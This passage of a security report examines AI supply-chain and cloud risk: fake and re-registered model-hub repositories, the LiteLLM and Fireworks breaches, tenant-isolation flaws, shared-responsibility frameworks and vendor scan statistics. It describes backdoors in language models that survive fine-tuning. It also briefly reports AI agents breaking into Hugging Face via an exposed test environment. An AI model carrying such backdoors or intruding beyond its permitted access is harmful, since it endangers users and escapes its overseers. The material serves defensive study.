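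The most useful defences are also familiar. A company can open each untrusted dataset on a separate virtual machine with no route to internal systems, give the machine a short-lived credential for that dataset alone, and delete it afterwards. The two flaws would then have exposed little beyond the attacker's own upload. This costs more than processing many datasets on shared workers, and staff must still check the results before they enter the main system. But no one can guarantee finding every flaw in the loader, and isolation limits the damage from those that are missed.

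### Impostors on model hubs

The Hugging Face intruders attacked the hub itself. Most users are more likely to meet an attacker who simply publishes something there.

On 7 May 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Its publisher had copied the description of a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main addition was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, that step failed without a visible error.

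The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people ran the script, and no estimate of the number of victims is available. An attacker can fake the popularity figures that a newcomer might use to choose a safe download.

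HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script, which contacted the same web address, in six repositories under another account. The account's owner had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before the report. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

The thieves used an AI model only as bait for an ordinary crime. Impostors have long used look-alike names on sites that distribute Python and JavaScript packages, and Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes the same practice with false organisation names on Hugging Face. The theft is relevant to pipelines because people who download models often have cloud credentials on the same computer. HiddenLayer tells victims to replace those credentials as well as their passwords. If an engineer at the hospital company had run the script on a work laptop, the thieves might have been able to reach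 the training bucket.

### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker can also take over a genuine model's name. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author and model name, in the form AuthorName/ModelName, and many programs fetch models by that identifier alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could re-register the author name and upload a different model under the old identifier.

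Whether users notice that an author name has become free depends on how it happened. If the author deleted the account, requests for the model fail, which gives engineers a reason to investigate. If the author transferred the model to another organisation before deleting the account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. The code keeps working, so engineers have little reason to update it. Once an attacker registers the old author name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the same request fetches the attacker's version.

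Suppose a start-up makes the base model that the hospital company fine-tunes. A larger firm buys the start-up, moves the model to its own account and closes the old one. The hospital company's training script still uses the old account name, and it works for a year. Then a stranger registers that name, and the script downloads the stranger's files. The training job that loads them has access to the patients' letters.

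Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both listed models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each test, they registered an abandoned author name and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote access. Deploying the model gave them access to the environment that served it. On Google's cloud, this was a dedicated container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, the access came with the permissions of the customer's model service, which an intruder could use as a starting point. The researchers removed the harmful code afterwards and do not report any criminal use of the method.

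The tests also show the limits of a trusted catalogue. Google put a green tick beside models it had verified could be deployed, and a customer might easily have read the tick as a sign that the model was safe. After the researchers' report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an author, and it now blocks their deployment. These scans could still miss a name that someone re-registers before the next check.

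Users have a simple defence called pinning, in which the program requests one exact version of the model, identified by a hash, instead of the latest files under that name. If an attacker recreates the name, the download fails because the attacker cannot produce different files with the same hash. A company can also check the model, copy it to its own storage and never fetch it from the hub again. Both methods preserve any backdoor that was in the first download.

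### What each control proves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file stores a short description of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. The format has no place for instructions, so loading the file should not run any code supplied by its author unless the loading program has a flaw. The format doesn't make other files in the folder safe or check whether the weights are the right ones, so a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model.

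**Scanning** means searching files for known malware or suspicious instructions, sometimes by opening them on an isolated machine. A file that passes may still contain malware the scanner didn't recognise. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter made detection harder by surrounding the harmful code with an imitation of ordinary model code and keeping the malware on another website. They could replace it there at any time without changing a file on the hub.

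**Signing.** Here the limits are easiest to see in a worked case. The hospital company fine-tunes its model on the supplier's letters, and nobody notices the 300 wrong doses. When training ends:

1. The pipeline computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with a private key that only the company's release system can use.
3. Before a serving machine loads the model, it computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

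A month later, an intruder with a stolen storage credential replaces the weights with an altered version. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the signed list, so the serving machine refuses to load it. The intruder can write a new list but cannot sign it. This check gives strong protection and takes little time, about a minute for a 64-gigabyte model hashed at one gigabyte per second.

The original model passes the same check every time but still recommends the wrong dose, because it learned that dose before the pipeline computed the first hash. The signature proves only that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them. It does not show whether the training data were clean, whether the model is accurate, or whether the signer examined it. If the intruder had taken over the release system instead of the bucket, the altered model would also have a valid signature.

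The user must also know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign a fake model with their own key and the signature will still verify. Some systems, such as Sigstore, tie each signature to a login identity and record it in a public log, which makes misuse easier to spot, but the user must still decide which identity to trust.

**Build provenance** is a record of how a file was produced. For a container image, it lists the source code, the build service, the other inputs and the hash of the result. SLSA, a widely used software-security framework, grades these records by how hard they are to fake. Its first build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires the build service to sign the record, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the code it is building. The third level matters in a pipeline compromise because it is meant to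 stop an intruder who controls one build job from forging that job's record.

A training run can have a similar record, with hashes of the dataset, base model and training code, but it is harder to verify. An outsider can rebuild some ordinary software and check that the result is identical. Large training runs seldom produce exactly the same weights twice, because thousands of chips may add numbers in slightly different orders. Repeating a run the size of Olmo 3's would also cost millions of dollars. In practice, the outsider has to trust whoever ran the training to record it honestly.

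**An AI bill of materials** is an inventory of the models, datasets and software libraries in a system, with their versions, suppliers and preferably hashes. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. The inventory is only a declaration by whoever compiled it, so it proves very little by itself. It becomes useful when an outside component is found to be compromised. HiddenLayer's warning named seven malicious repositories, and a company with a current inventory could search for all seven in minutes instead of asking every engineer.

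The table applies these controls, along with pinning, to the cases above.

| Control | False Privacy Filter | Abandoned name | 300 wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-only weights | No help, since the script was a separate file | Blocks code in the weights file, but not a substitute model | No help |
| Scanning | May catch the script | May catch hidden code | No help unless the scan checks doses |
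| Pinning | No help with a first download | Blocks the new files | No help |
| Signature check | Blocks it if OpenAI signs the real model and the user insists on that signature | Blocks it if the user insists on the original developer's signature | No help |
| Build provenance | Exposes the lack of a trustworthy origin, if the user requires a record | Same | Identifies the dataset that went into the model |
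| AI bill of materials | Helps find affected machines afterwards | Helps if it lists hashes as well as names | Helps find every model trained on the letters |

None of these controls would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. A hub has to accept files from unknown users, so it cannot require a trusted signature on every upload. Instead, the machines that open those files need to be isolated and have narrow credentials.

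### How often the controls are missing

Saraf and Balassiano searched public code on GitHub for programs that fetch Hugging Face models. They found thousands of repositories, including some from well-known projects, that referred to models by names an attacker could register. They also found such names in documentation, example notebooks and default settings, from which other developers copy code. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several of the affected models. The researchers do not report how many projects they searched, so their count shows that the problem is widespread but not what share of projects it affects. A project that pins its models or keeps its own copies would be in much less danger than one that downloads the latest version every time.

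Ayrey's count of 6,003 datasets with working credentials has a similar gap. It is a minimum, because a scanner finds only the kinds of keys it is designed to detect. Without the total number of datasets, we can't use the count to estimate how likely a given dataset is to contain a working key. We also can't tell from it how many of the keys an attacker had already used.

The fixes differ in how many people have to act. Google's daily scan covers every customer who deploys a model from its catalogue, whether or not they know about name reuse. Pinning works only in projects whose developers add it, and thousands of developers would have to do so separately. A hub could remove most of the problem at once by never releasing a deleted author's name, though it would then need a way to deal with names that people registered by mistake or in bad faith. When Saraf and Balassiano published their findings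 in September 2025, Hugging Face still allowed reuse.

The hospital company can act without waiting for the hub. It uses one base model, so an engineer could copy the files to the company's own bucket, record their hashes and change the training script in an afternoon. Restricting the training job's credentials would take longer, because someone has to work out which files the job needs, but it would also limit the damage from a malicious file that gets past every other check.

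## How one compromise spreads through shared infrastructure

A break-in at one company can harm others in four main ways. The intruder may find credentials that open another company's systems, tamper with software that many companies install, get past the barriers between customers on a shared machine, or hide a backdoor in a model that others build on. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that a compromised AI supplier can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure.

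### From a security scanner to a supplier of training data

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, searches container images for known flaws. Developers run it automatically on their build machines, which often also hold the credentials for publishing their software.

After an earlier attack, which Aqua disclosed on 1 March 2026, the company replaced its credentials but did not cancel all the old ones at the same moment. The replacement took a few days. Aqua says the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces what happened next:

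1. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and tampered with the add-ons that run it on GitHub. The add-ons searched build machines for credentials and sent them to the attackers.
2. From 20 March, a self-spreading program used stolen tokens to publish altered JavaScript packages, including 28 from one publisher and 16 from another.
3. On 23 March, the attackers altered tools from Checkmarx, another security company.
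4. On 24 March, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway program, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.
5. On 27 March, they did the same to Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

One of the two LiteLLM versions ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even if no program was using the gateway.

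Researchers confirmed the malicious releases by examining them, but the links between the stages are less certain. Datadog concludes that each stage reused "access or tradecraft" from the one before, but reused tradecraft could mean only that the methods were similar. Help Net Security reports that the LiteLLM attack involved a maintainer's account but does not explain how the attackers got into it.

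Mercor, which supplies training data to several AI laboratories, said at the end of March that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data, but that claim is less reliable than Mercor's statement because extortionists have a reason to exaggerate what they took.

Mercor also said it was one of thousands of affected companies, but this is an estimate, not a count of confirmed thefts. Download figures can't establish the number either, because a build system may download the same package many times a day, and one of the two malicious versions of LiteLLM ran its code only if people used a particular part of the program. Datadog still advises anyone who installed either version to replace every credential the machine could reach. That is sensible for a company that cannot prove the code never ran, but counting all such companies as victims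 would overstate the total.

### The breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks AI is an inference company with more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, including keys customers had stored there. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, the company reported that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models from a limited set of accounts.

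By then, Fireworks had been breached a second time. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that an outside cloud provider hosting Fireworks' research machines was attacked on 23 October, and that an intruder used the provider to reach those machines the next day. An unnamed source cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said the intruder took tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

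Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify users' conversations with its AI assistant. The table shows when Notion and others learned of the breaches. Its sources are David, Notion's timeline in UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, and a report by the Russian business site Инк.

| Date | Who told whom | What they reported |
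|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Fireworks told Uber | Someone had misused credentials; the access to Uber's data was on 7 October |
| 30 October | Cursor told its customers | Attackers had distributed a malicious programming tool the day before |
| 2 November | Fireworks told Notion | An intruder had got in, but apparently reached only synthetic test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks told Notion | The intruder might have reached real customer data |
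| From 9 November | Notion told affected customers | The intruder had obtained transcripts of AI chats |
| 10 November | Uber told US state attorneys general | The intruder had obtained drivers' personal data |

Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the morning after the first warning, but that was ten days after the second breach, and its customers waited 16 days. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruder obtained transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, and that most could not be matched to a customer. But the transcripts contained whatever people had typed, which could include passwords.

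The timing suggests that Notion's data leaked in the second breach. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, makes the same connection. If so, the data leaked through a supplier of Notion's supplier. However, David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Notion, Uber and Cursor.

#### How a read-only key led to a malicious update

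Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage bucket. The bucket held records of programming sessions, mostly from 2025, and a few contained working credentials that users or their AI agents had left in the text. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the intruder used these credentials to enter Cursor's business software, which held more credentials.

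One of the stolen credentials let the intruder change what Cursor's extension marketplace delivered. On 29 October, the marketplace served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 developers received the copy, which tried to install a persistent backdoor on their computers (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). There is no report that the intruder entered Anthropic's own systems.

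The read-only restriction worked as intended, but it did not limit what someone could do with the files' contents. Companies commonly judge a key's danger by the actions it permits, but Cursor would also have needed to search the records for credentials before sharing them.

The intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks. David reports that Uber's alerts did not go off. Инк reports that nearly 150,000 drivers were affected.

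#### Why the delays matter

Fireworks was one of at least 14 AI development and hosting platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November, according to a count by the cloud security company Wiz cited in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group. It tracked two customers' stolen keys, and in both cases someone had tested them within 30 minutes. Large-scale LLMjacking began on the fourth day in one case and the seventh in the other.

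At that speed, a thief would have plenty of time to test a key even in the two days before Fireworks warned Uber. A prompt warning can still prevent most of the cost, since the heavy use came days later. But a supplier that waits until it knows exactly what was taken may warn its customers too late. An early warning that turns out to be wrong creates some extra work for a customer. The first warning may also understate the problem, as Notion's experience shows.

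### Flaws in shared software and machines

A flaw in a widely used program can weaken every machine that runs it, even if nobody has tampered with the program. Wiz discovered such a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use the company's AI chips, and Nvidia fixed it in July 2025.

A container should have access only to its own files and the chips its operator assigns to it. The toolkit that connects those chips runs a helper program with full rights over the machine before the container starts. The helper accepted settings from the container image without checking them, so a malicious image could make it run an attacker's code outside the container. On a machine with several tenants, the attacker could then read or change the others' data and models. Many AI clouds use the toolkit, and each remained exposed until its operator installed the fix.

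Wiz had found another kind of failure at SAP, a German business-software company whose AI Core service trains and runs customers' models on shared machines. In research published in 2024, Wiz's team started with the rights of an ordinary customer running a training job. Network rules should have kept that job away from SAP's internal services, but it could take on an identity that the rules exempted. Some of those services required no login. By combining several such gaps, the team gained administrator rights over the cluster and could reach other customers' files and cloud credentials. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published them, and Wiz said the research had not compromised any customer's data.

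The team at SAP did not need to escape from its container, so a flawless Container Toolkit would not have stopped it. A provider has to separate tenants on the machine, in the network, in storage and in its own management tools. A separate virtual machine for each tenant is a stronger barrier than a container, and renting a whole physical machine means that no other tenant shares it. But neither would help if the management tools accept commands from any tenant.

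Separation can also fail without an attacker. On 23 September 2025, Google discovered a fault in Vertex AI, its service for running models, that had sent some answers to the wrong recipients. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) reports that the fault affected a limited number of answers from certain third-party models, but none from Google's own. For a hospital, sending one discharge letter to a stranger would be a privacy breach even if it happened by accident.

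An attacker can get into rented machines without breaking the provider's separation between customers. The AI agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 had first used a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

### Backdoors in inherited models

A company that builds on someone else's model also takes on any backdoor in it. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for a single organisation to fully check the public datasets and outside models it uses. Their programme therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models, since the buyer often cannot see how the developer trained them.

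Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a backdoor, because examples without the trigger do not directly train the model against the hidden behaviour. The backdoor disappears only if learning the new task happens to disrupt the weights that produce it.

Retraining is less likely to remove a backdoor when the user changes only part of the model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the stop-sign backdoor described earlier, tested this with a backdoored model for American road signs. Only the final layers were retrained, on clean pictures of Swedish signs, so the earlier layers, which had learned to detect the trigger, stayed the same. When the trigger appeared, the new model's accuracy fell by about 25 percent on average. The backdoor still disrupted the model's answers, but it no longer produced the particular mistake the attacker had chosen.

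Changing all the weights does not guarantee that a backdoor is removed either. Hu and colleagues' folder-name backdoor survived clean training, but clean preference training switched off a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. If later training mainly removes behaviour similar to what it teaches, fine-tuning on discharge letters might weaken a backdoor that changes the doses in such letters, but would probably leave one that makes an agent run a malicious command. No experiment has compared the two.

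The amount of training may also matter. Clean pretraining slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but a company with 20,000 letters would train for far less time than they did.

The evidence for inherited backdoors comes from experiments, while criminals have already exploited stolen credentials and tampered packages. Responding to a backdoor in a popular model would be difficult. Fireworks had a list of customers to warn, but the publisher of an open-weight model often does not know who downloaded it, and some of those users may have published altered versions under other names. A company can replace a stolen password, but to remove an inherited backdoor it would have to choose another base model and repeat its fine-tuning.

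### The arithmetic of common failure

Suppose 100 companies each have a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.02 = 2 whether the companies use separate systems or share one, but sharing a system changes how the failures are distributed.

If 100 companies use separate systems, each with an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.02¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. If the companies share one system with the same chance of failing, and its failure always affects all of them, the chance is 2 percent.

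| | Independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one company fails | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that at least ten fail | About 1 in 29,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | About 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ | 2% |

Sharing a system therefore makes both a year without any failure and a disaster for everyone much more likely. A company that looks only at its own risk sees no difference, because its chance of failure is 2 percent in both columns, but a regulator responsible for all 100 hospitals in a region would see a very large one. This is the danger behind compounded dependence, a term from a 2023 Atlantic Council report.

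Few real systems match either column. Breaches at shared providers often reach only some customers, as at Fireworks, but an outage of a central login service may affect nearly everyone. Companies with their own servers are not fully independent either, because they may all install the same Trivy release or Container Toolkit.

A small shared risk is enough to make up nearly all of the chance that every company fails at once. Suppose each of 100 companies has a 1.5 percent chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 0.5 percent chance of an event that brings them all down. The expected number of failures is still almost exactly 2, but the chance that all 100 fail is now about 0.5 percent, practically all of it from the shared event.

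### Whether large providers are safer

The usual reply is that large providers replace systems that were worse. A hyperscaler can afford specialists who watch for attacks around the clock, and can repair a flaw once for thousands of customers. A small hospital may have two people looking after all its computers. If moving to a large provider cuts the chance of failure enough, customers are better off even though they now share a risk.

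How much safer a shared provider must be depends on the harm from companies failing together. Suppose sharing a provider cuts each of 100 companies' annual chance of failure from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, but a failure always affects all 100. The expected number of company failures per year drops from 2 to 0.2. If 100 simultaneous failures do the same total harm as 100 separate ones, sharing cuts the expected harm by a factor of ten. Sharing is worse only if failing together multiplies the total harm by more than ten.

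A multiplier of ten seems unlikely for companies whose customers' addresses leak. Hospitals are a harder case, because ambulances can take patients elsewhere when one hospital loses its systems, but not when its neighbours have lost theirs too. A hospital that can go back to paper for a day has a much lower multiplier, so keeping a workable fallback may do as much good as choosing a different provider.

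The tenfold reduction in this example is an assumption, and public incidents don't provide a real figure. Google's misdirected answers and the flaws at SAP show that even large providers can fail to keep tenants separate. The companies acknowledged or fixed these failures after someone looked for them. A small company with no specialists may never discover a similar failure, so comparing published incidents would be unfair to large providers. A fair comparison would need the rates of serious breaches among similar customers, some using large providers and some running their own machines.

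A strong provider also does not protect customers from weaknesses in their other suppliers. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* reports that Vercel, a cloud platform for web applications, blamed a 2026 breach on a small outside AI tool and told customers to change their secrets. Even if hyperscalers are safer than the servers they replace, their customers may add several smaller suppliers and end up giving attackers more ways in than before.

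Concentration can also come from ownership. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep the hub open. The deal would put the largest model hub under the same owner as the leading AI chips and the Container Toolkit. Nvidia could spend more on the hub's security than Hugging Face could alone. Common ownership does not by itself connect the two companies' systems, but the risk of a common failure would rise if Nvidia merged their logins, build systems or signing keys. An attacker with one stolen administrator credential might then be able to reach both the models and the software that runs them.

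## How responsibility is divided between cloud provider and customer

Under the shared responsibility model, the cloud provider secures the buildings, machines and basic services, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. According to Google Cloud's general guide, customers do most of the work on rented infrastructure, less on a managed platform, and least with finished software. At every level, the provider secures the network and physical machines, while the customer protects its data and controls access to it. NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) recommends checking the details for each product because duties vary widely, particularly among finished applications.

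The hospital company rents its chips from a neocloud, so it does most of the work itself. CoreWeave divides responsibility by layer. It supplies a working machine with chips, drivers and a fast network, and the customer is responsible for everything they run on it. CoreWeave also provides storage, but it does not "organize, protect, or clean" the data that customers put there. Its terms of service include a formal version of this division, *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?*, which makes the customer solely responsible for software and data.

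The provider and the customer may both have to act on a single component. CoreWeave supplies the machines' operating system image and chip drivers, but the customer decides when to install a new version, at least until the old one is no longer supported. This protects a long training run from an unwanted update. But if a program in the image has a flaw like the one in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the customer may not install the fix until weeks after the provider publishes it.

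### Versions written for AI

The general shared responsibility model has no separate place for training data or model weights, so several organisations have written versions for AI. Microsoft's version has three layers. The platform layer contains the model, its weights and its training data. The application layer is the software that connects the model to users and other systems, and the usage layer covers how people use the AI. Whoever performs a task generally has to secure it, so a Microsoft e-book explains that a customer building its own model on Microsoft's machines secures the model, the data and the applications. Microsoft recommends that customers start with its finished products and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. This would reduce their security work, but Microsoft also has a commercial interest in recommending products it sells.

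The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts customers into five levels by how much of the model they own, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. The hospital company is at the fourth level, fine-tuning someone else's model. AWS's example of this level is summarising patient records. AWS tells these customers to treat the model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data it was trained on. It says only people cleared for that data should use the model, because there is no way to block particular users from part of what the model learned. AWS prefers that customers keep personal data out of training and supply it through retrieval when needed. Fine-tuning on discharge letters would go against that advice unless the company removed everything that could identify a patient.

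The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a much more detailed list, the *AI Controls Matrix*. The first version (2025) contained 243 controls and five roles: cloud provider, model provider, application provider, AI customer, and "orchestrated service provider", meaning a platform that connects models to a business's systems. The matrix records which roles normally own each control, and some controls are shared, as Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* notes. The June 2026 version has 247 controls, of which 13 deal with model security, including the protection of weights, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). It comes with a 320-question self-assessment form for suppliers. Customers can use the answers to compare suppliers, but the answers are only the suppliers' claims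 until someone checks them.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, calls for exactly one accountable party per component rather than several, so that companies cannot simply blame each other after an incident. Its main example is a prompt injection that makes a chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's vulnerability to the attack, the cloud provider for keeping tenants apart, and the application developer for letting the chatbot reach the data. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and having an incident plan.

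CoSAI does not always follow its own rule. For rented infrastructure, its summary table marks the platform layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI also makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, although the application developer does it. Microsoft and AWS would make the hospital company responsible for its fine-tuned model. CoSAI would agree if "model provider" means whoever last trained the model, but then the company also inherits the duty to trace the training data to their sources, which it cannot do for a base model whose training data are not public. If the term means the original developer, CoSAI holds that developer accountable for fine-tuning it may not know about.

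CoSAI also states that AWS has no published shared responsibility model for AI. This is fair, because AWS's matrix lists what customers should prioritise at each level of ownership but does not assign each task to AWS or the customer. Customers therefore cannot compare the Microsoft, AWS and CoreWeave documents row by row.

### Three incidents at the hospital company

The table applies the division to three incidents, assuming the hospital company runs its own gateway program on rented machines. The reporting column covers what the companies would need to tell each other and the people affected. Whether they must do so by law depends on the country and the data involved.

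| Incident | Who could have prevented it | Who could have seen it | Who has to report it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder with a stolen credential alters letters in the training bucket | The hospital company | The hospital company, if it logs changes or compares hashes | The hospital company, to its clinicians, patients and regulators | Patients and the hospital company |
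| Someone copies the fine-tuned weights | The hospital company if the thief used its credential; the neocloud if the thief was its administrator or escaped from another tenant's container | Whichever company keeps the logs for that route | The neocloud, to the hospital company, if the theft was on its side; the hospital company, to patients and regulators | The hospital company, and patients if the weights reveal their data |
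| An intruder takes over the gateway | The hospital company | The hospital company, and any outside services whose keys the gateway stores | The hospital company, to those services and to anyone whose data leaked | The hospital company, which usually gets the bill |

The cloud provider can do little about the altered letters, because the request to change them comes with a valid credential. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) separates what Google does from what customers should consider doing. Google encrypts stored data by default and cleans the training data for its own Gemini models. Customers decide whether to keep old versions of their files and whether to run automated checks on their own training data for statistical oddities, such as a sudden rise in missing values. Such checks could easily miss the 300 wrong doses in the supplier's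 20,000 letters, because they affect only 1.5 percent of the letters and each dose might be normal for some other patient.

Copied weights are harder to deal with because the company that owns them may have no way to detect the copying. If one of the neocloud's administrators reads the weights from a machine's memory, any record of it is in the neocloud's logs, so the hospital company needs a contract that promises a prompt warning and access to those logs. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI shared responsibility* asks customers to monitor their own applications and report incidents to Google as necessary. It lists monitoring the platform and responding to incidents among Google's duties, but not telling customers about them, so a customer has to look for that promise elsewhere in its contract. CoSAI does include notification among the platform provider's duties. Google Cloud's general guide says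 that responsibilities for handling incidents are not easy to define, and the late and changing warnings after the Fireworks breaches show how much this can matter.

After an intrusion through a gateway, investigators want to see the intruder's prompts and the model's responses. Curry and Beanish note that Vertex AI does not log either by default, apart from configurable monitoring for abuse. A hospital that turned on full logging would have better evidence, but also another store of patient data to protect.

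People who are harmed usually turn to the organisation they dealt with. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement fare policy. A patient who received a wrong dose would likewise hold the hospital responsible, whichever supplier caused the error. The hospital could then recover from the supplier only what its contracts and the law allow.

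### Work that nobody has agreed to do

Nobody has agreed to check the base model's training data on the hospital company's behalf. The hub stores the files and the neocloud runs them, but neither promises to examine what the model learned. The developer may have screened the data, but open-weight licences commonly exclude any warranty. CoSAI expects model providers to verify their data sources, but its framework is voluntary. The hospital company is therefore responsible for a model it cannot properly inspect, because available tests do not reliably find backdoors.

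Paying for a hosted model would help somewhat, because it would give the customer a contract. AWS warns that these customers must check two sets of terms, one for the cloud service and one for the model. A promise about the service, such as its response time, does not cover the model's training data.

Other tasks go unassigned, such as searching records for credentials that still work before sharing them, as Cursor needed to do, or warning everyone who uses a backdoored open-weight model. The hospital company can assign some of these tasks by contract, for instance by paying its letter supplier to have a pharmacist check every dose. But it has much less influence over the volunteers who maintain its base image.

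### What scans of customers' accounts show

Measurements suggest that many customers do not meet their responsibilities, or do not realise that a setting is theirs to change. Tenable, which sells cloud-security software, publishes the most specific figures for AI services, based on data collected automatically from the cloud accounts and machines that its products scan. The 2025 percentages below come from Tenable (2025) and from Tenable's *The AI Security Dilemma* and *Research Reveals Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable*. The 2026 percentages come from Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* and a summary by IT Brief New Zealand.

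| Edition | Sample | What Tenable found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cloud workloads with AI software | At least one critical flaw left unpatched | 70%, against 50% of workloads without AI software |
| 2025 | Organisations using Amazon SageMaker notebooks | At least one notebook with full administrator ("root") access, the default | 91% |
| 2025 | Organisations using Google's Vertex AI notebooks | At least one notebook with an over-privileged default account | 77% |
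| 2025 | Organisations using Amazon Bedrock | At least one training bucket without an explicit block on public access | 14% |
| 2025 | Organisations using Amazon Bedrock | At least one training bucket with overly broad permissions | 5% |
| 2026 | All organisations scanned | Over-privileged roles that AWS's AI services can take on | 18% |
| 2026 | All organisations scanned | Unused cloud credentials, or ones nobody had replaced on schedule | 65% |

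The scans for the 2026 edition ran from April to October 2025, with some AI findings from as late as December (Tenable, 2026). The two editions report different measures, so they do not show whether customers are improving.

Most of these figures count organisations with at least one bad setting, which makes large organisations look worse. If 10 percent of notebooks have root access and the settings are independent, an organisation with 20 notebooks has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one with root access. The 91 percent figure therefore does not mean that 91 percent of notebooks are badly configured. Root access doesn't let an outsider in, but it gives an intruder more power over the machine.

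The 14 percent figure is also easy to misread, because a bucket without an explicit block is public only if someone grants public access. The comparison between 70 and 50 percent is more informative, but the difference may partly reflect the amount of software on each machine, since AI software often brings many extra packages. Tenable's figures also don't show how many of these weaknesses attackers used.

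Tenable has a commercial interest in alarming results, and *The AI Security Dilemma* ends by recommending a kind of security platform that Tenable sells. The sample consists of environments scanned with Tenable's own products. Buyers of these products may be more careful than average, or may have bought them because they had problems, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The same commercial interest affects a 2025 survey that Tenable commissioned and developed with the Cloud Security Alliance. The survey reports that 58 percent of respondents were adopting "exposure management", which is Tenable's line of business.

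Internet scans can cover organisations that buy no security products. A researcher's program contacts public addresses, checks whether each is running a model server, and counts the servers that accept requests without a login. Scans find real openings, and Microsoft's account of attacks on exposed gateways shows that criminals look for them too. But an address rarely shows whether a server belongs to a hospital, a student or a researcher who set it up as a decoy. Breach surveys rely on organisations' own reports of what happened to them, so they measure harm more directly, but they miss breaches that victims never noticed.

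### Bad settings and who chose them

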